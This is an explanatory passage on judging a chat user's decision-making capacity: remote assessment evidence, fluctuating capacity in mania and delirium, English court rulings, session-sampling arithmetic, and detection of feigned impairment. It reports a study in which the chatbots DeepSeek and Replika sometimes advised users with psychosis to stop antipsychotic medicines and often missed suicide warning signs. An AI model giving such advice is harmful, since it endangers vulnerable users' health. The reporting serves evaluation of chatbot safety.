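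Kuruvilla and colleagues found five studies of remote assessment, three of which explicitly assessed capacity. In all five, extra staff supported the remote specialist. Only one study compared video with in-person judgments. In it, doctors at an Australian memory clinic considered whether patients could make a will, drive or live alone. Overall agreement between video and in-person assessments was moderately high (kappa 0.63) and similar to agreement between two in-person assessments (0.53), but these figures seem to be for diagnosis, and agreement about capacity varied between the three decisions. A nurse had also tested the patients in person beforehand. The study is reasonable evidence for assessment by a doctor on video with a nurse in the room, but not for assessment by a chatbot alone with a user.

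Voice lets a listener hear slurring, tone, hesitation and sometimes another person prompting the user. A voice assistant that converts speech to text before the model receives it may lose much of this. *Feasibility study of assessing the Preclinical Alzheimer Cognitive Composite (PACC) score* notes that video adds facial expression and attentiveness. Video also shows eye contact, clothing and part of the room. In hospital, *Validation of the 4AT for assessing recovery from delirium* used simple visible signs such as eye opening, frowning and an anxious look.

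Some physical signs are hard to judge even over video. In a small concussion study, *Investigation of Study Procedures to Estimate Sensitivity and Reliability*, video worked very well for checking how the eyes turn inwards as an object approaches, but poorly for the finger-to-nose test of coordination. Charles, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Characteristics, Barriers, and Facilitators of Virtual Decision-Making Capacity Assessments*, surveyed 31 Canadian professionals who assess capacity, only eight of whom had done so virtually. Respondents worried about missing body language, being unable to set practical tasks and not knowing whether somebody was coaching the person. They also warned that an assessor might mistake a connection delay for slow thinking.

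A telephone call rules out any task the person has to see. The Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a screening test of memory and thinking, has a maximum score of 30 in person or by video. The telephone version drops the visual items and has a maximum of 22, according to *Eligibility screening older research participants using remote cognitive assessment*. An assessor on the telephone also cannot tell whether the person is writing down the words they are supposed to remember.

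*A prospective study of remote delirium screening using the modified K-4AT* tested 108 patients in hospital with COVID-19. The screening tool, a Korean version of the 4AT, identified all 13 patients who had delirium, with a specificity of about 98%. It will probably be less accurate elsewhere, because the study had so few cases and chose the cut-off from the same data. The patients were also in hospital, where staff could check on them.

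The written tests show that screening can be useful even when people type their answers. Three studies of Test Your Memory, which people fill in themselves, gave a combined sensitivity of 94% and specificity of 66% for dementia. A low score therefore multiplies the odds of dementia by about 2.8 (the likelihood ratio), and a good score multiplies them by about 0.09. These figures assume that the person completes the test without help. Even then, a good score does not show that someone like EVR can carry out a decision.

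### Typing rhythm, spending and calendars

A chat app could record how someone types as well as what they send. Long gaps between keys, frequent deletions or a change from the person's usual speed might reflect sedation, low mood or trouble finding words, but they might also reflect a new phone, cold hands or an interruption from a child. An assistant that receives only the finished message has none of this information.

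In 2016 Luca Giancardo and colleagues analysed how long 85 people, about half of whom had early Parkinson's disease, held down each key while typing. A score based on these timings would rank a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person about 81% of the time. But the study measured a movement disorder, and many people with early Parkinson's disease can make their own decisions, so slow or irregular typing is at best a reason to ask how someone is.

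Account activity is more relevant to the knowing-doing gap because it can show what people do after a conversation. Some companies now sell personal agents that can browse the web, send email and buy things through a user's connected accounts. An agent with access to a user's calendar, email and spending might find that the user, who promised to discuss their anticoagulant with a doctor, has missed three appointments and not collected a prescription since spring.

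The records can mislead, however. A neighbour may have collected the prescription, or the user may have paid in cash. The agent's help can also hide the problem, because if the agent books the appointment, sends the reminder and pays the bill, the account will look well organised even if the user could not have done any of this alone. That help may be exactly what the person needs, but the record is then no evidence that they can follow through on their own.

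Missed payments are also only slightly more common among people who later develop dementia. In a 2020 study, Lauren Nicholas and colleagues examined the credit records of more than 81,000 older Americans who lived alone. Six years before diagnosis, 7.7% of those who later developed dementia had missed payments, compared with 7.3% of similar people who did not. The difference was statistically significant, but the likelihood ratio was only about 1.05, so a missed payment is very weak evidence that someone is developing dementia. A sudden run of missed payments by someone who has always paid on time would be more worrying, but the agent would still need to find out whether they were confused, short of money or on holiday.

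## Capacity that comes and goes, seen from a single session

A person may be unable to follow an explanation at 9 a.m. and able to discuss it sensibly by noon. Clinicians speak of fluctuating capacity when someone has the capacity for a kind of decision at some times but not at others. This is one reason Appelbaum recommends more than one assessment. A chat assistant may have only one conversation to judge from, and the user may not act until hours or weeks after it ends.

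### How fast capacity can change

The table gives typical time courses, though individuals vary a lot.

| Cause | How fast the person's state can change | How long the problem usually lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Dementia with Lewy bodies | Within minutes or hours | Clear and confused spells alternate for years |
| Acute distress | Within minutes | Minutes to days |
| Intoxication | Within minutes to a couple of hours | Hours, sometimes into the next day |
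| Delirium | Over hours or a few days, then up and down within each day | Days to weeks, occasionally months |
| Mania | Over days or weeks | Weeks to months, often with long healthy periods between episodes |

Large swings in attention and alertness are among the main features of dementia with Lewy bodies, a disease in which abnormal clumps of protein build up in brain cells. A man with the disease may stare at his breakfast without answering, then at eleven talk accurately about selling his car. His good spells also become less good over the years as the disease progresses.

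Intoxication and distress usually don't last long, and the best response is often to wait. The body clears roughly one British unit of alcohol an hour, so someone who finishes a bottle of wine at midnight may still feel the effects at breakfast. Most people keep their capacity while they are upset, but a person who has just heard that they have cancer may take in nothing for the rest of the appointment and ask good questions the next day.

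Delirium, which is hard to detect from typed answers alone, often gets worse in the evening and at night. A patient can seem well on the morning ward round and try to pull out a drip at 2 a.m.

Mania changes more slowly. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) describes P, a 48-year-old former electrician who has had about 20 hospital admissions. His manic episodes last a few months each. Between episodes he has good insight into his illness, and he and the people who know him regard him as entirely well.

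### How often mania removes capacity, and how soon it returns

*Mental capacity to make decisions on treatment* (Owen, Richardson and colleagues, 2008) covers 350 consecutive admissions to psychiatric wards in London. According to a summary by NEJM Clinician, 60% of all patients lacked capacity to make treatment decisions, as did 81% of those with schizophrenia and 97% of those with mania. The researchers assessed patients a median of two days after admission and never more than eight. Fewer than 40 patients had mania, so changing the verdict on two of them would have moved the 97% by more than five points.

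In an earlier study, *Capacity to consent to treatment in patients with acute mania* (2006), Beckett and Chaplin found a much lower figure, judging that 31 of 50 inpatients (62%) lacked capacity. Timing probably explains part of the difference, because when patients were too ill to agree to take part, the researchers came back after they had improved. The interview was also less structured, and the researchers dropped a separate test of appreciation, meaning whether patients believed the information applied to them, though one of the remaining questions touched on this. That omission could matter a great deal, because Gergel and Owen report that incapacity in mania is strongly associated with a loss of appreciation.

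The 97% figure is therefore the better guide to the first days in hospital. Neither figure applies to everyone with mania, since people who are admitted to a psychiatric ward tend to be the most severely ill. In Beckett and Chaplin's study, 49 of the 50 patients could state a choice but only 22 passed the test of understanding, so a clear "yes, I'll stay on it" was almost no evidence of capacity.

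The London team also measured recovery. In *Retrospective views of psychiatric in-patients regaining mental capacity* (2009), Owen, David and colleagues interviewed 200 of the 350 patients, with all kinds of diagnosis, and found that 115 lacked capacity for their main treatment decision. They saw 94 of the 115 again at discharge or after a month, whichever came first. The other 21 refused a second assessment or left hospital before the researchers could see them. Of the 94, 35 (37%) had regained capacity when reassessed, a median of 27 days later. The recovery rate among all 115 would be 30% if none of the 21 had recovered and 49% if all of them had.

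The paper's headline figure of 83% is the share of the 35 recovered patients who said that doctors had made the right decisions on their behalf, not a recovery rate.

Probably more than 37% of people with mania regain capacity within a month. In *Regaining mental capacity for treatment decisions following psychiatric admission*, Owen and colleagues (2010) compared diagnoses in the same group of 115. The odds of still lacking capacity after a month were 3.62 times as high for patients with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder as for those with mania. If half the patients with mania had recovered, for example, about 22% of the other group would have. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.13 to 11.6, so the true gap could be small or very large. Gergel and Owen write that people with mania often regain capacity in about a month.

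All these patients were receiving treatment in hospital. Someone who spends a manic episode at home, talking to a chatbot, may take longer to recover.

Recovery is also gradual, often with no exact moment when capacity returns. Gergel and Owen warn that a person's opinions can change during mania, and that some changes look like better insight or coherent reasoning while the episode continues. One sensible conversation is therefore weak evidence that an episode has ended.

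Hospital records may not show these changes. In the London records that Brown and colleagues examined, the patient lacked capacity in 69% of assessed admissions with bipolar disorder. Only 1.1% of all assessments had a missing or ambiguous outcome, such as "fluctuating capacity". Staff nearly always recorded a yes or no, so a later reader could not tell from that entry whether the patient's capacity changed that evening.

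### Single decisions and continuing ones in the English courts

In the *JB* judgment of 2021, Lord Stephens explained that the "material time" in the Mental Capacity Act is when the person needs to make the specific decision. He added that a court will usually make a general, forward-looking assessment on the day of the hearing, but should qualify it if there is evidence that the person's capacity fluctuates. An article on fluctuating capacity by Landmark Chambers, a group of English barristers, quotes this passage.

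The rule is fairly easy to apply to a single act, such as signing a will, but harder to apply when someone has to make related decisions every day.

*Royal Borough of Greenwich v CDM* concerned a 64-year-old woman with a personality disorder and unstable diabetes. A judge decided in 2018 that her capacity to manage her diabetes fluctuated. He said she had capacity when she made appropriate decisions and lacked it when she made "manifestly inappropriate" ones. Because this test judges her capacity by her choices, it is in tension with the rule that an unwise choice does not prove incapacity.

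The case returned to court in 2019 with new expert evidence. Curtice (2020), in *Fluctuating capacity*, explains that the second judge, Mr Justice Newton, asked whether managing diabetes was a series of "micro-decisions" or one "macro-decision". He treated it as one macro-decision because what CDM ate affected her blood sugar, which affected how much insulin she needed and whether she had to go to hospital. He accepted that she might sometimes be able to make a micro-decision, but concluded that she lacked capacity because she could not manage her diabetes as a whole.

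The experts had also told the court that when CDM looked calm, nobody could tell whether her emotions were still disrupting her thinking. They thought she sometimes accepted insulin because she depended on other people rather than because she understood the danger. So even for people in the same room, a cooperative answer on a calm day was poor evidence that she had capacity.

In *Cheshire West and Chester Council v PWK*, also from 2019, Sir Mark Hedley had to decide whether a young man could make decisions about his home, care, contacts, internet use, money and car. PWK might well have capacity when relaxed, but many things made him anxious, and then he often could not use the relevant information. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Fluctuating capacity* sets out the judge's distinction between isolated decisions, such as making a will, and repeated ones that may come up at short notice,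 as PWK's did. The judge took a "longitudinal view", looking at PWK's abilities over time instead of at one moment, and found that PWK lacked capacity in all these areas.

Carers then start from the assumption that the person cannot decide. They must still act in the person's best interests, consider whether and when capacity may return, and take account of the person's wishes. Sir Mark said that the closer PWK was to having capacity when a decision arose, the more weight his views should carry.

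The obvious cost falls on PWK's good days. He could be relaxed, understand his options and choose well, and his carers could still have the final say. Landmark Chambers argues that this conflicts with the Act in several ways:

- it reverses the presumption of capacity;
- it allows others to decide even if the person's impairment isn't preventing a decision at that moment;
- it weakens the duty on carers to take reasonable steps to check capacity for each decision;
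- it offers the best-interests procedure as a safeguard, although nobody should be deciding for a person who has capacity.

A judge can instead describe in advance when the person will lack capacity. In *Wakefield v DN*, the court declared that a man could decide about his home and care except during a "meltdown", a state of extreme anxiety, and a care plan described the triggers. Such an order leaves the person free to decide at other times, but it works only if carers can recognise when the person lacks capacity. In *A Local Authority v PG*, Mrs Justice Lieven chose the longitudinal view. She thought care workers would find an order like the one in *Wakefield* close to impossible to use, because the woman's capacity varied with anxiety and each worker might have seen a different part of an episode.

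The question is not settled, and lawyers do not even agree about *CDM*. Mental Capacity Law and Policy regards the 2019 judgment as close to *PWK*, while Landmark Chambers reads it as a finding that her capacity did not truly fluctuate, so it would not support the longitudinal view. The argument on the wording of the Act seems stronger to Landmark Chambers, but judges keep facing the practical problem. Dobson reports in the Law Gazette that Mr Justice Cobb, who had made the order in *DN*, took the longitudinal view in March 2025 on a 31-year-old woman's residence, care and contact with her mother. He also ordered the council to write a support plan to moderate the risks of this approach.

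A chat user may face both one-off and ongoing decisions. Signing over a house happens once, so a conversation just before the signature is relevant evidence. Taking warfarin is more like managing diabetes, because the right dose depends on recent blood tests, diet and other medicines. A person can discuss tonight's tablet well in one session and be unable to manage the treatment over a month.

### What one session can miss

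Suppose that an illness impairs someone on 20% of days. If they talk to an assistant on a randomly chosen day, there is a 20% chance that they are impaired that day. With five sessions on independently chosen days, the chance that they are unimpaired for all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that they are impaired for at least one is about 67%. Raising that chance to at least 95% would take 14 sessions.

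A session on a bad day helps only if the assistant notices the problem. Doctors in Sessums and Zembrzuska's review identified 42% of patients without capacity. If the assistant did as well, and 20% of sessions fell on bad days, each session would have an 8.4% chance of catching an impairment (0.20 × 0.42), and five sessions would have about a 36% chance. False alarms would also add up. At the doctors' rate of about 5% per assessment, someone who was never impaired would have a 23% chance of at least one false alarm in five sessions. This is the chance if mistakes are independent, but an assistant that misreads someone's unusual writing style once will probably do it again.

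The 67% also depends on the bad days being scattered at random and on the user being equally likely to log in on any day. Neither assumption is likely to hold, and the next table shows what happens when they fail.

| Pattern over a year | Chance that one session falls on a bad day | Chance that at least one of five does |
|---|---|---|
| Bad days scattered at random, equal use on all days | 20% | 67% |
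| One 73-day episode, sessions on five days in a row | 20% | 21% |
| One 73-day episode, sessions 73 days apart | 20% | 100% |
| Scattered bad days, user logs in three times as often when impaired | 43% | 94% |
| Scattered bad days, user logs in a quarter as often when impaired | 6% | 26% |

In mania, the spacing of sessions can matter more than their number, because the bad days cluster. Five chats in one week reveal little more than one chat would, since the person is probably well for all of them or ill for all of them. If the five chats were spread evenly over the year, at least one would be sure to fall within a 73-day episode.

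Illness may also affect when users choose to log in. Someone who is manic and sleeping three hours a night may write all the time, so the assistant is more likely to see their bad days. Someone with delirium may be too drowsy to write. In the last row of the table, the user has as many bad days as in the first, but the assistant sees far fewer of them.

Time of day can also hide impairment. A woman with dementia who is clearest in the morning and asks all her questions at breakfast will seem well in every session, no matter how many she has. A person may also be impaired for only 20 minutes of a "bad day", so a session on that day can still fall outside those 20 minutes.

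### Errors in both directions

A user may have capacity during a session but lose it before making a later decision. One morning, a woman with Lewy body dementia discusses her anticoagulant with an assistant, gives good reasons for taking it and decides to continue. By evening she is confused and throws the tablets away. The assistant may have been right about her capacity in the morning, but its judgment did not apply to her decision that evening.

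A user who is confused in one session can also be clear-headed in a later one. For example, a man with a fever mixes up his tablets on Friday night. By Monday he has recovered, and he asks how to change his will. If the assistant still treats him as confused, it may answer vaguely or urge him to let his son handle the will, even though his son may be the person he wants to remove from it.

Scott and Ruck Keene (2021) warn in *Fluctuating capacity in context* that a mistaken finding of capacity can end in serious harm or death, and that professionals who override a valid refusal can be liable for it. They also note a less visible mistake, in which a person without capacity agrees to whatever the professional proposes and nobody checks whether they have capacity.

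CDM's history shows how serious a mistaken finding of capacity can be. For two years before September 2017, professionals consistently judged that she could manage her diabetes, yet she was admitted to hospital 11 times, mostly because of the condition. In October 2018 an ambulance crew assessed her capacity and did not take her to hospital after she refused to go. She got worse overnight and became barely responsive, and her blood sugar was too high to record. The judge's later finding does not prove that the crew misjudged that refusal. Still, separate assessments had repeatedly left her in danger, and Curtice notes that confused instructions to care staff made matters worse.

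How long a session's evidence stays useful depends on the illness. If the 73 bad days form a single episode and the user is clear today, the chance that tomorrow is a bad day is only 1 in 292. If the bad days are scattered at random, the chance is still 1 in 5. Clustering makes an episode easy to miss, but it also makes the next day easier to predict. A clear chat with someone prone to mania is therefore reasonable evidence about their capacity to make a decision tomorrow, but weak evidence about their capacity months later. If the person has delirium, their capacity is uncertain even on the evening after a clear chat.

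### Memory in place of repeated visits

Stored notes from earlier chats can give an assistant a baseline, unless the user has lost the history by starting a new account, but they are not the same as repeat assessments. A clinician chooses when to return and can ask the same questions under similar conditions, so a difference in the answers can indicate a change in capacity. An assistant has notes only from the occasions when the user wrote, and it can't tell from a two-week gap whether the user was on holiday or in hospital.

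A short summary also loses detail. "User asked about stopping anticoagulant" could describe a careful discussion or an hour of disconnected messages. If the summary includes "user was confused", a later session has that judgment but not the messages it was based on, and the user may only have mistyped a question. A dated note with an example would be more useful, especially if it named the decision the user was considering.

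OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a narrow form of memory, introduced in May. A model trained to reason about safety writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations that may bear on a serious risk. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to such a risk, not for general personalisation. OpenAI keeps them for "a limited time" but does not specify how long. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create the notes and how long the model should consider them.

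The company tested conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations and measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that emerged within one long conversation | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
| Risk that emerged across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

The second row is the one relevant to fluctuating capacity because it concerns what carries over between sessions. GPT-5.5 Instant was ChatGPT's default model at the time. The results suggest that notes can help a model detect a pattern that no single conversation contains. The size of the benefit is hard to judge because OpenAI published no starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, and it is unclear from the announcement whether the figures are relative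 changes or percentage points.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score is a reason for caution, because an error in a summary can affect every later conversation that uses it. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries.

The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI says it may later explore similar methods for biology or cybersecurity, but it does not mention decision-making capacity. A user who couldn't explain their tablets on Tuesday and could on Wednesday would fall outside the system's purpose, unless one of the covered risks also came up. The design could probably be adapted, but a note about capacity would need to expire quickly, because a person with delirium or a hangover may have recovered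 before anyone reads it.

An assistant has one advantage over a clinic, which is that it may hear from someone more often. P's doctors might see him for half an hour a month, and he tends to seem in control when an episode begins. An assistant he talked to every day could notice that his messages had become longer and more irritable over ten days. It may also be available at 3 a.m., when a person with delirium may be at their worst and a memory clinic rarely sees anyone. A doctor who asks a manic patient about sleep has to rely on the answer, but if an assistant receives timestamps, messages at midnight, two, four and six every night for a week are direct evidence that the user is sleeping very little. New parents and night-shift workers produce the same pattern, so the assistant would still have to ask why.

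### A calmer user on the seventh day

According to BNT News, the news site of Bulgarian National Television, two 2026 studies from Wroclaw Medical University in Poland tested ChatGPT, DeepSeek and the companion chatbot Replika in simulated conversations on seven consecutive days instead of in a single session. In the first, researchers played people with depression whose suicidal thoughts became more serious. In the second, they played people with psychosis who heard voices or believed that someone was watching them or poisoning their food.

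On the last day of the depression study, the simulated user seemed calmer and better but gave subtle signs of saying goodbye. ChatGPT recommended seeking help in all nine runs, DeepSeek in four and Replika in one.

Błażej Misiak, who heads the university's psychiatry department, calls sudden calm after a deep crisis one of the most misleading signals. It can mean that the person is improving or that they have decided to end their life. A chatbot that saw only the seventh day would have had little reason to worry. But the preceding days changed the meaning of the calm, and the user had described them to all three chatbots. DeepSeek and Replika often failed to act on that history.

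ChatGPT's nine out of nine is encouraging but does not show that it was responding to the change. It may have kept recommending help because the user had needed it all week. BNT News mentions no comparison with users who had really recovered, and a chatbot that sent everyone for help would get the same score. Nine runs per chatbot is also a small sample, and real people may hide their intentions better than a scripted user, or show them more plainly.

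The study measured responses to suicide risk, and a person at risk of suicide may or may not have capacity, but fluctuating capacity poses a similar difficulty. A calm, orderly message may mean that an episode has ended or that the user is having a good hour in the middle of it.

Advice in one session can affect the user's capacity in the next. In the psychosis study, DeepSeek and Replika sometimes suggested stopping prescribed antipsychotic medicines, and potentially harmful advice appeared in 21% of DeepSeek's conversations and 37% of Replika's. The researchers recorded no suggestions of this kind from ChatGPT. Someone who stops an antipsychotic during a clear spell may relapse weeks after the conversation that led them to stop.

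### Decisions made while well

People who expect to lose capacity can plan for it. When well, P wants doctors to treat him at the first signs of mania, even if he objects at the time, because earlier episodes led him to lose nearly everything in his flat. The signs he lists are fast speech, irritability, grandiosity, "bible-bashing", travelling, and talking about philosophical questions.

Gergel and Owen explain why English law in 2015 did not give him what he wanted. An advance decision can refuse a treatment but can't demand one, and an advance statement of wishes is not binding. A lasting power of attorney lets someone else make decisions once he loses capacity, but mental health law takes over if the treatment is compulsory. The Netherlands had allowed people to bind themselves to treatment since 2008, though few did so because the safeguards were so complicated.

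Gergel and Owen propose a "self-binding directive" that would make P's warning signs a reason to assess his capacity. Doctors could treat him against his will under the directive only if the assessment found that he had lost capacity, and he could change or cancel the directive whenever he had capacity. This meets the main objection to such documents, that they let a person's earlier decision overrule his current one while he is still able to decide. But someone must still judge when P has lost capacity, and must do so early in an episode, when he is most persuasive.

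The follow-up study from London gives the idea some support, since 29 of the 35 patients who regained capacity approved of the decisions doctors had made for them. Some may have said so hoping to leave hospital sooner, although the interviewers told them their answers would not affect their treatment. Among the patients who still lacked capacity and could answer the question, 41% approved.

Scott and Ruck Keene recommend advance planning for people whose capacity fluctuates. They say the Court of Protection should be involved early when someone has capacity now but is likely to lose it in specific circumstances, and give the example of a woman whose case concerned the arrangements for giving birth.

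A chat user could write a simpler version while well, by asking the assistant to save a note such as "If I start messaging all night about a new business, ask how much I've slept and suggest that I ring my sister before I spend anything." The assistant could then recognise which changes matter for this person. For P, asking about philosophy can be an early symptom, though most people who ask about it are just interested in the subject.

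The note would carry less authority than a directive that P had drawn up with his doctors, because nobody would have checked that the user had capacity when they wrote it, or that a controlling partner had not written it for them. The assistant could treat it as a reason to ask a question or suggest a delay, either of which would do little harm if the user turns out to be well. But the user could remove the note, like a trusted contact, just when it was needed.

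## Users who pretend to be impaired or pretend to be well

Asking "how much have you slept?" helps only if the user answers honestly. Feigning means deliberately presenting an impairment one does not have, and concealment means deliberately hiding or playing down a real one. Both also happen in clinics, where staff can compare a patient's story with tests, records and what they see on the ward.

### Why people feign impairment

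Some people pretend to be ill to see how a chatbot responds. *Exploring the potential of ChatGPT as a digital advisor* describes how, in 2023, doctors and psychologists at a psychiatric clinic in Meiringen, Switzerland, played patients with psychosis, depression or an adjustment disorder in chats with ChatGPT. Journalists and curious users run similar tests.

Other users may feign impairment to get sympathy or rehearse a claim. Someone who plans to tell an insurer that a car accident ruined their memory could try the story on a chatbot first and ask which parts sound wrong. Psychiatrists call feigning "malingering" when the person wants an outside reward, such as money, drugs or a way to avoid prosecution. Testers and lonely users who feign confusion are not malingering, but their messages might look the same.

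A chatbot can't award compensation, so users probably have less financial motive to feign impairment in a chat than in a disability assessment. But there appear to be no published figures on how many chat users do so.

### How performance validity tests work

Neuropsychologists use performance validity tests to check whether a person's low scores reflect their real ability. Many look hard but are easy. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* (Walczyk, Sewell and DiBenedetto, 2018) describes the Test of Memory Malingering, in which a person looks at 50 line drawings. The examiner then shows each drawing beside a new one and asks which the person has seen before. After a second round of learning and testing, a score below about 45 raises suspicion, because even patients with real memory problems usually do better.

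Someone who remembers none of the drawings can still guess, and will get about 25 right on average. The number of correct guesses follows a binomial distribution, so the probability of getting 17 or fewer is

P(X ≤ 17) = [C(50,0) + C(50,1) + … + C(50,17)] ÷ 2⁵⁰ ≈ 0.016

where C(50,k) is the number of ways to get exactly k answers right. Only about 16 in every 1,000 people who guess throughout would score so low. A person who does so has probably recognised many of the drawings and deliberately chosen the wrong ones.

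Feigned impairment is harder to detect with shorter tests. With ten two-choice questions, a guesser has a 5.5% chance of getting two or fewer right, so only a score of 0 or 1 (about 1.1%) would be as unusual as 17 out of 50. Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum (2020), in *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, recommend the binomial calculation for hearing tests because a fixed "chance" score of 50% doesn't account for how widely guessers' scores vary.

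*Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) applies the same logic to a theft suspect who claimed to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji repeatedly showed the man two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. He chose the wrong set more than ten times in a row. Someone who was guessing would have about a 0.1% chance of being wrong ten times in a row, so he almost certainly worked out which set was worth more and deliberately chose the other.

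*Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that a substantial proportion of feigners deliberately answer at random, which produces the same scores as honest guessing. A cut-off near 45 catches many of these people, but failing it is weaker evidence of intent. Someone who scores 35 has done worse than most patients, perhaps because they were feigning, were sleepy or did not care about the test.

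### How often a failed test is right

Roor, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Performance Validity Test Failure in the Clinical Population*, cite an average sensitivity of 69% and specificity of 90% for well-researched performance validity tests. People whose performance is invalid are therefore 6.9 times as likely to fail as people whose performance is valid (a likelihood ratio of 0.69 ÷ 0.10). Invalid performance includes poor effort as well as feigning.

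The meaning of a failed test also depends on the base rate of feigning. *A Laboratory Word Memory Test Analogue Differentiates Intentional Feigning from True Responding* (Shelley-Tremblay, Eyer and Hill, 2019) gives estimates of 30 to 40% for feigned impairment in medicolegal evaluations, and higher rates in disability evaluations. Roor and colleagues pooled 47 studies of 6,484 patients in ordinary clinics and found that 16% failed a validity test. The rate was 10% in the four studies that excluded people with an outside incentive, such as a compensation claim.

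The first two rows of the table are Roor and colleagues' examples. The other two apply the same calculation to the middle of the forensic range and to an invented rate for chat users.

| Setting | Assumed base rate of invalid performance | Chance that a failed test is right |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic, no outside incentive | 10% | 43% |
| Clinic, possible outside incentive | 16% | 57% |
| Medicolegal evaluation | 35% | 79% |
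| Chat users (invented rate) | 2% | 12% |

The figures for ordinary clinics are probably too high, because they count every patient who failed the test as having performed invalidly. With a specificity of 90%, a tenth of honest patients would fail, so a failure rate of 10% is what one would expect if nobody had performed invalidly. A failure rate of 16% would imply a true rate of about 10% (0.06 ÷ 0.59). Specificity varies between tests, so these corrections are rough, but they make a single failed test look even less conclusive.

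Roor and colleagues recommend using several independent tests. If a patient fails two, the likelihood ratios multiply to about 48, which raises a 10% base rate to a probability of about 84%. This assumes that the tests' errors are independent, which may not be true of two memory tests taken by the same exhausted patient.

These tests are also least reliable for some of the people whose capacity is most in doubt. Roor and colleagues excluded studies of dementia and intellectual disability because the standard cut-offs wrongly flag too many of these patients. Among the studies they kept, one test flagged 72% of a group of patients with schizophrenia and related disorders, most of them inpatients. It also flagged 14 of 21 older Portuguese patients with mild cognitive impairment, most of whom had little schooling. Roor and colleagues thought many of these results were probably false alarms.

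People who feign impairment can also prepare. Experts disagree about how well the Word Memory Test, which uses pairs of related words, withstands coaching. Shelley-Tremblay and colleagues call it resistant because it looks like an ordinary memory test, while Walczyk and colleagues cite a warning that it may be particularly vulnerable.

A chat assistant could give a validity test in text, but an honest user could scroll up to find the words, and few people would answer 50 questions about word pairs before getting help with their medication. A score far below chance would still suggest deliberate errors, but an ordinary low score would be hard to interpret because the user might have been distracted.

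### Comparing test scores with daily life

Clinicians use other evidence alongside validity tests. *A case report and literature review of cognitive malingering and psychopathology* recommends combining clinical observation, tests and questionnaires to look for a gap between a person's scores and how independently they live. For example, a clinician might suspect feigning in a man who can't repeat three words in the clinic but drives there alone and manages a shop.

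Comparing a claimed impairment with the user's daily functioning works best when the claimed impairment is severe. Pace, Orrù and colleagues (2019) note in *Malingering Detection of Cognitive Impairment With the b Test Is Boosted* that people with mild cognitive impairment often manage daily life well, so good daily functioning does not show that someone is faking a mild impairment.

Pace and colleagues compared the mistakes made by 21 patients with mild impairment, 21 healthy older people and 21 healthy older people pretending to be impaired. Participants had to circle every letter "b" on pages that also contained letters such as "d" and "q". Patients mostly missed letters they should have circled, an average of 34 times. The pretenders missed 185 and also circled 412 wrong symbols, compared with 23 for the patients. The pretenders clearly had a mistaken idea of what mild impairment looks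 like. Statistical models distinguished them from patients with about 90% accuracy, though that figure may not hold elsewhere because the groups were so small.

An assistant can't see how a user behaves outside the chat, such as in a shop or on the drive to a clinic. It may notice a contradiction within the conversation, for example if a user says they forget everything within a minute but accurately refers to advice from an hour ago. But someone with severe memory loss could do this by rereading the earlier messages.

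Odd answers alone don't meet formal criteria for malingering. *Prevalence of symptom exaggeration among North American independent medical evaluation examinees* describes one set of criteria that researchers use, which requires both a substantial outside incentive and evidence from tests or the person's own account. The assessor must also rule out psychiatric, neurological and developmental explanations. An assistant usually can't establish the incentive or rule out the other explanations, so it would have little basis for accusing a user of faking.

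### Simulated patients, feigners and real patients

Researchers often test chatbots on simulated patients. *The Average Patient* (2026) compares the answers of 17 language models playing patients with those of real people, including people told to feign.

The comparison matches simulated patients with real people who have the same total score on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. The PHQ-9 rates how often a person has had each of nine symptoms, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). One person can reach a total of 18 by scoring 2 on every symptom, and another by scoring 3 on six symptoms and 0 on the other three. Simulated patients usually resemble the first person. At totals of 15 to 24, the models reported all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts in at least 99% of responses, while 47 to 62% of real people with the same totals did.

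The data on feigning come from an earlier study of university students. Of these, 69 had been injured, mostly psychologically, and 46 were uninjured and answered honestly. Another 39 uninjured students had to feign an injury to get a tuition discount, and the instructions said that nobody would ever find out. All three groups rated 20 symptoms of post-traumatic stress. The table shows how often each group answered "not at all", compared with injured students who had similar totals.

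| Group | "Not at all" answers relative to injured students |
|---|---|
| Uninjured students answering honestly | 0.99 times as often (95% interval 0.91 to 1.09) |
| Uninjured students told to feign | 0.90 times as often (0.75 to 1.03) |
| Language models playing an injured student | At most 0.37 times as often |

The feigners left out symptoms almost as often as real patients did. A statistical classifier distinguished 16 of the 17 models from the injured students but did no better than chance at distinguishing the feigners from them. With few injured students for comparison, this was a weak test and does not prove that feigners are undetectable. *Development of Cut Scores for Feigning Spectrum Behavior* reports that feigners usually claim more symptoms, and rarer ones, than real patients, which makes them fairly easy to detect unless they have learned about the disorder. The feigning students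 had little reason to exaggerate, since an ordinary injury would have earned them the discount.

*The Average Patient* explains the models' uniform answers with an "information budget". Simulated patients can differ only through their instructions or through random variation in the model's answers. Naming one of four severity levels provides at most two bits of information, and the models' answers to individual questions varied little. The models seem to have answered each question at the level typical of the named condition. Longer instructions helped only partly. When the models played 400 clients with different life histories, only 43 to 68% of their PHQ-9 answer patterns were distinct, compared with 97 to 98% for real people with the same total scores.

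Testing a chatbot on simulated patients who have every symptom cannot show whether it notices when a symptom is absent. In simulated interviews, patients whose instructions came from a real person's answers lacked, on average, 18.8% of the eight symptoms assessed. An AI interviewer correctly judged whether each symptom was present 96 to 98% of the time, while one that always answered "present" would have scored 81%. Patients whose instructions named only a severity had almost every symptom, so both interviewers would have scored nearly the same on them.

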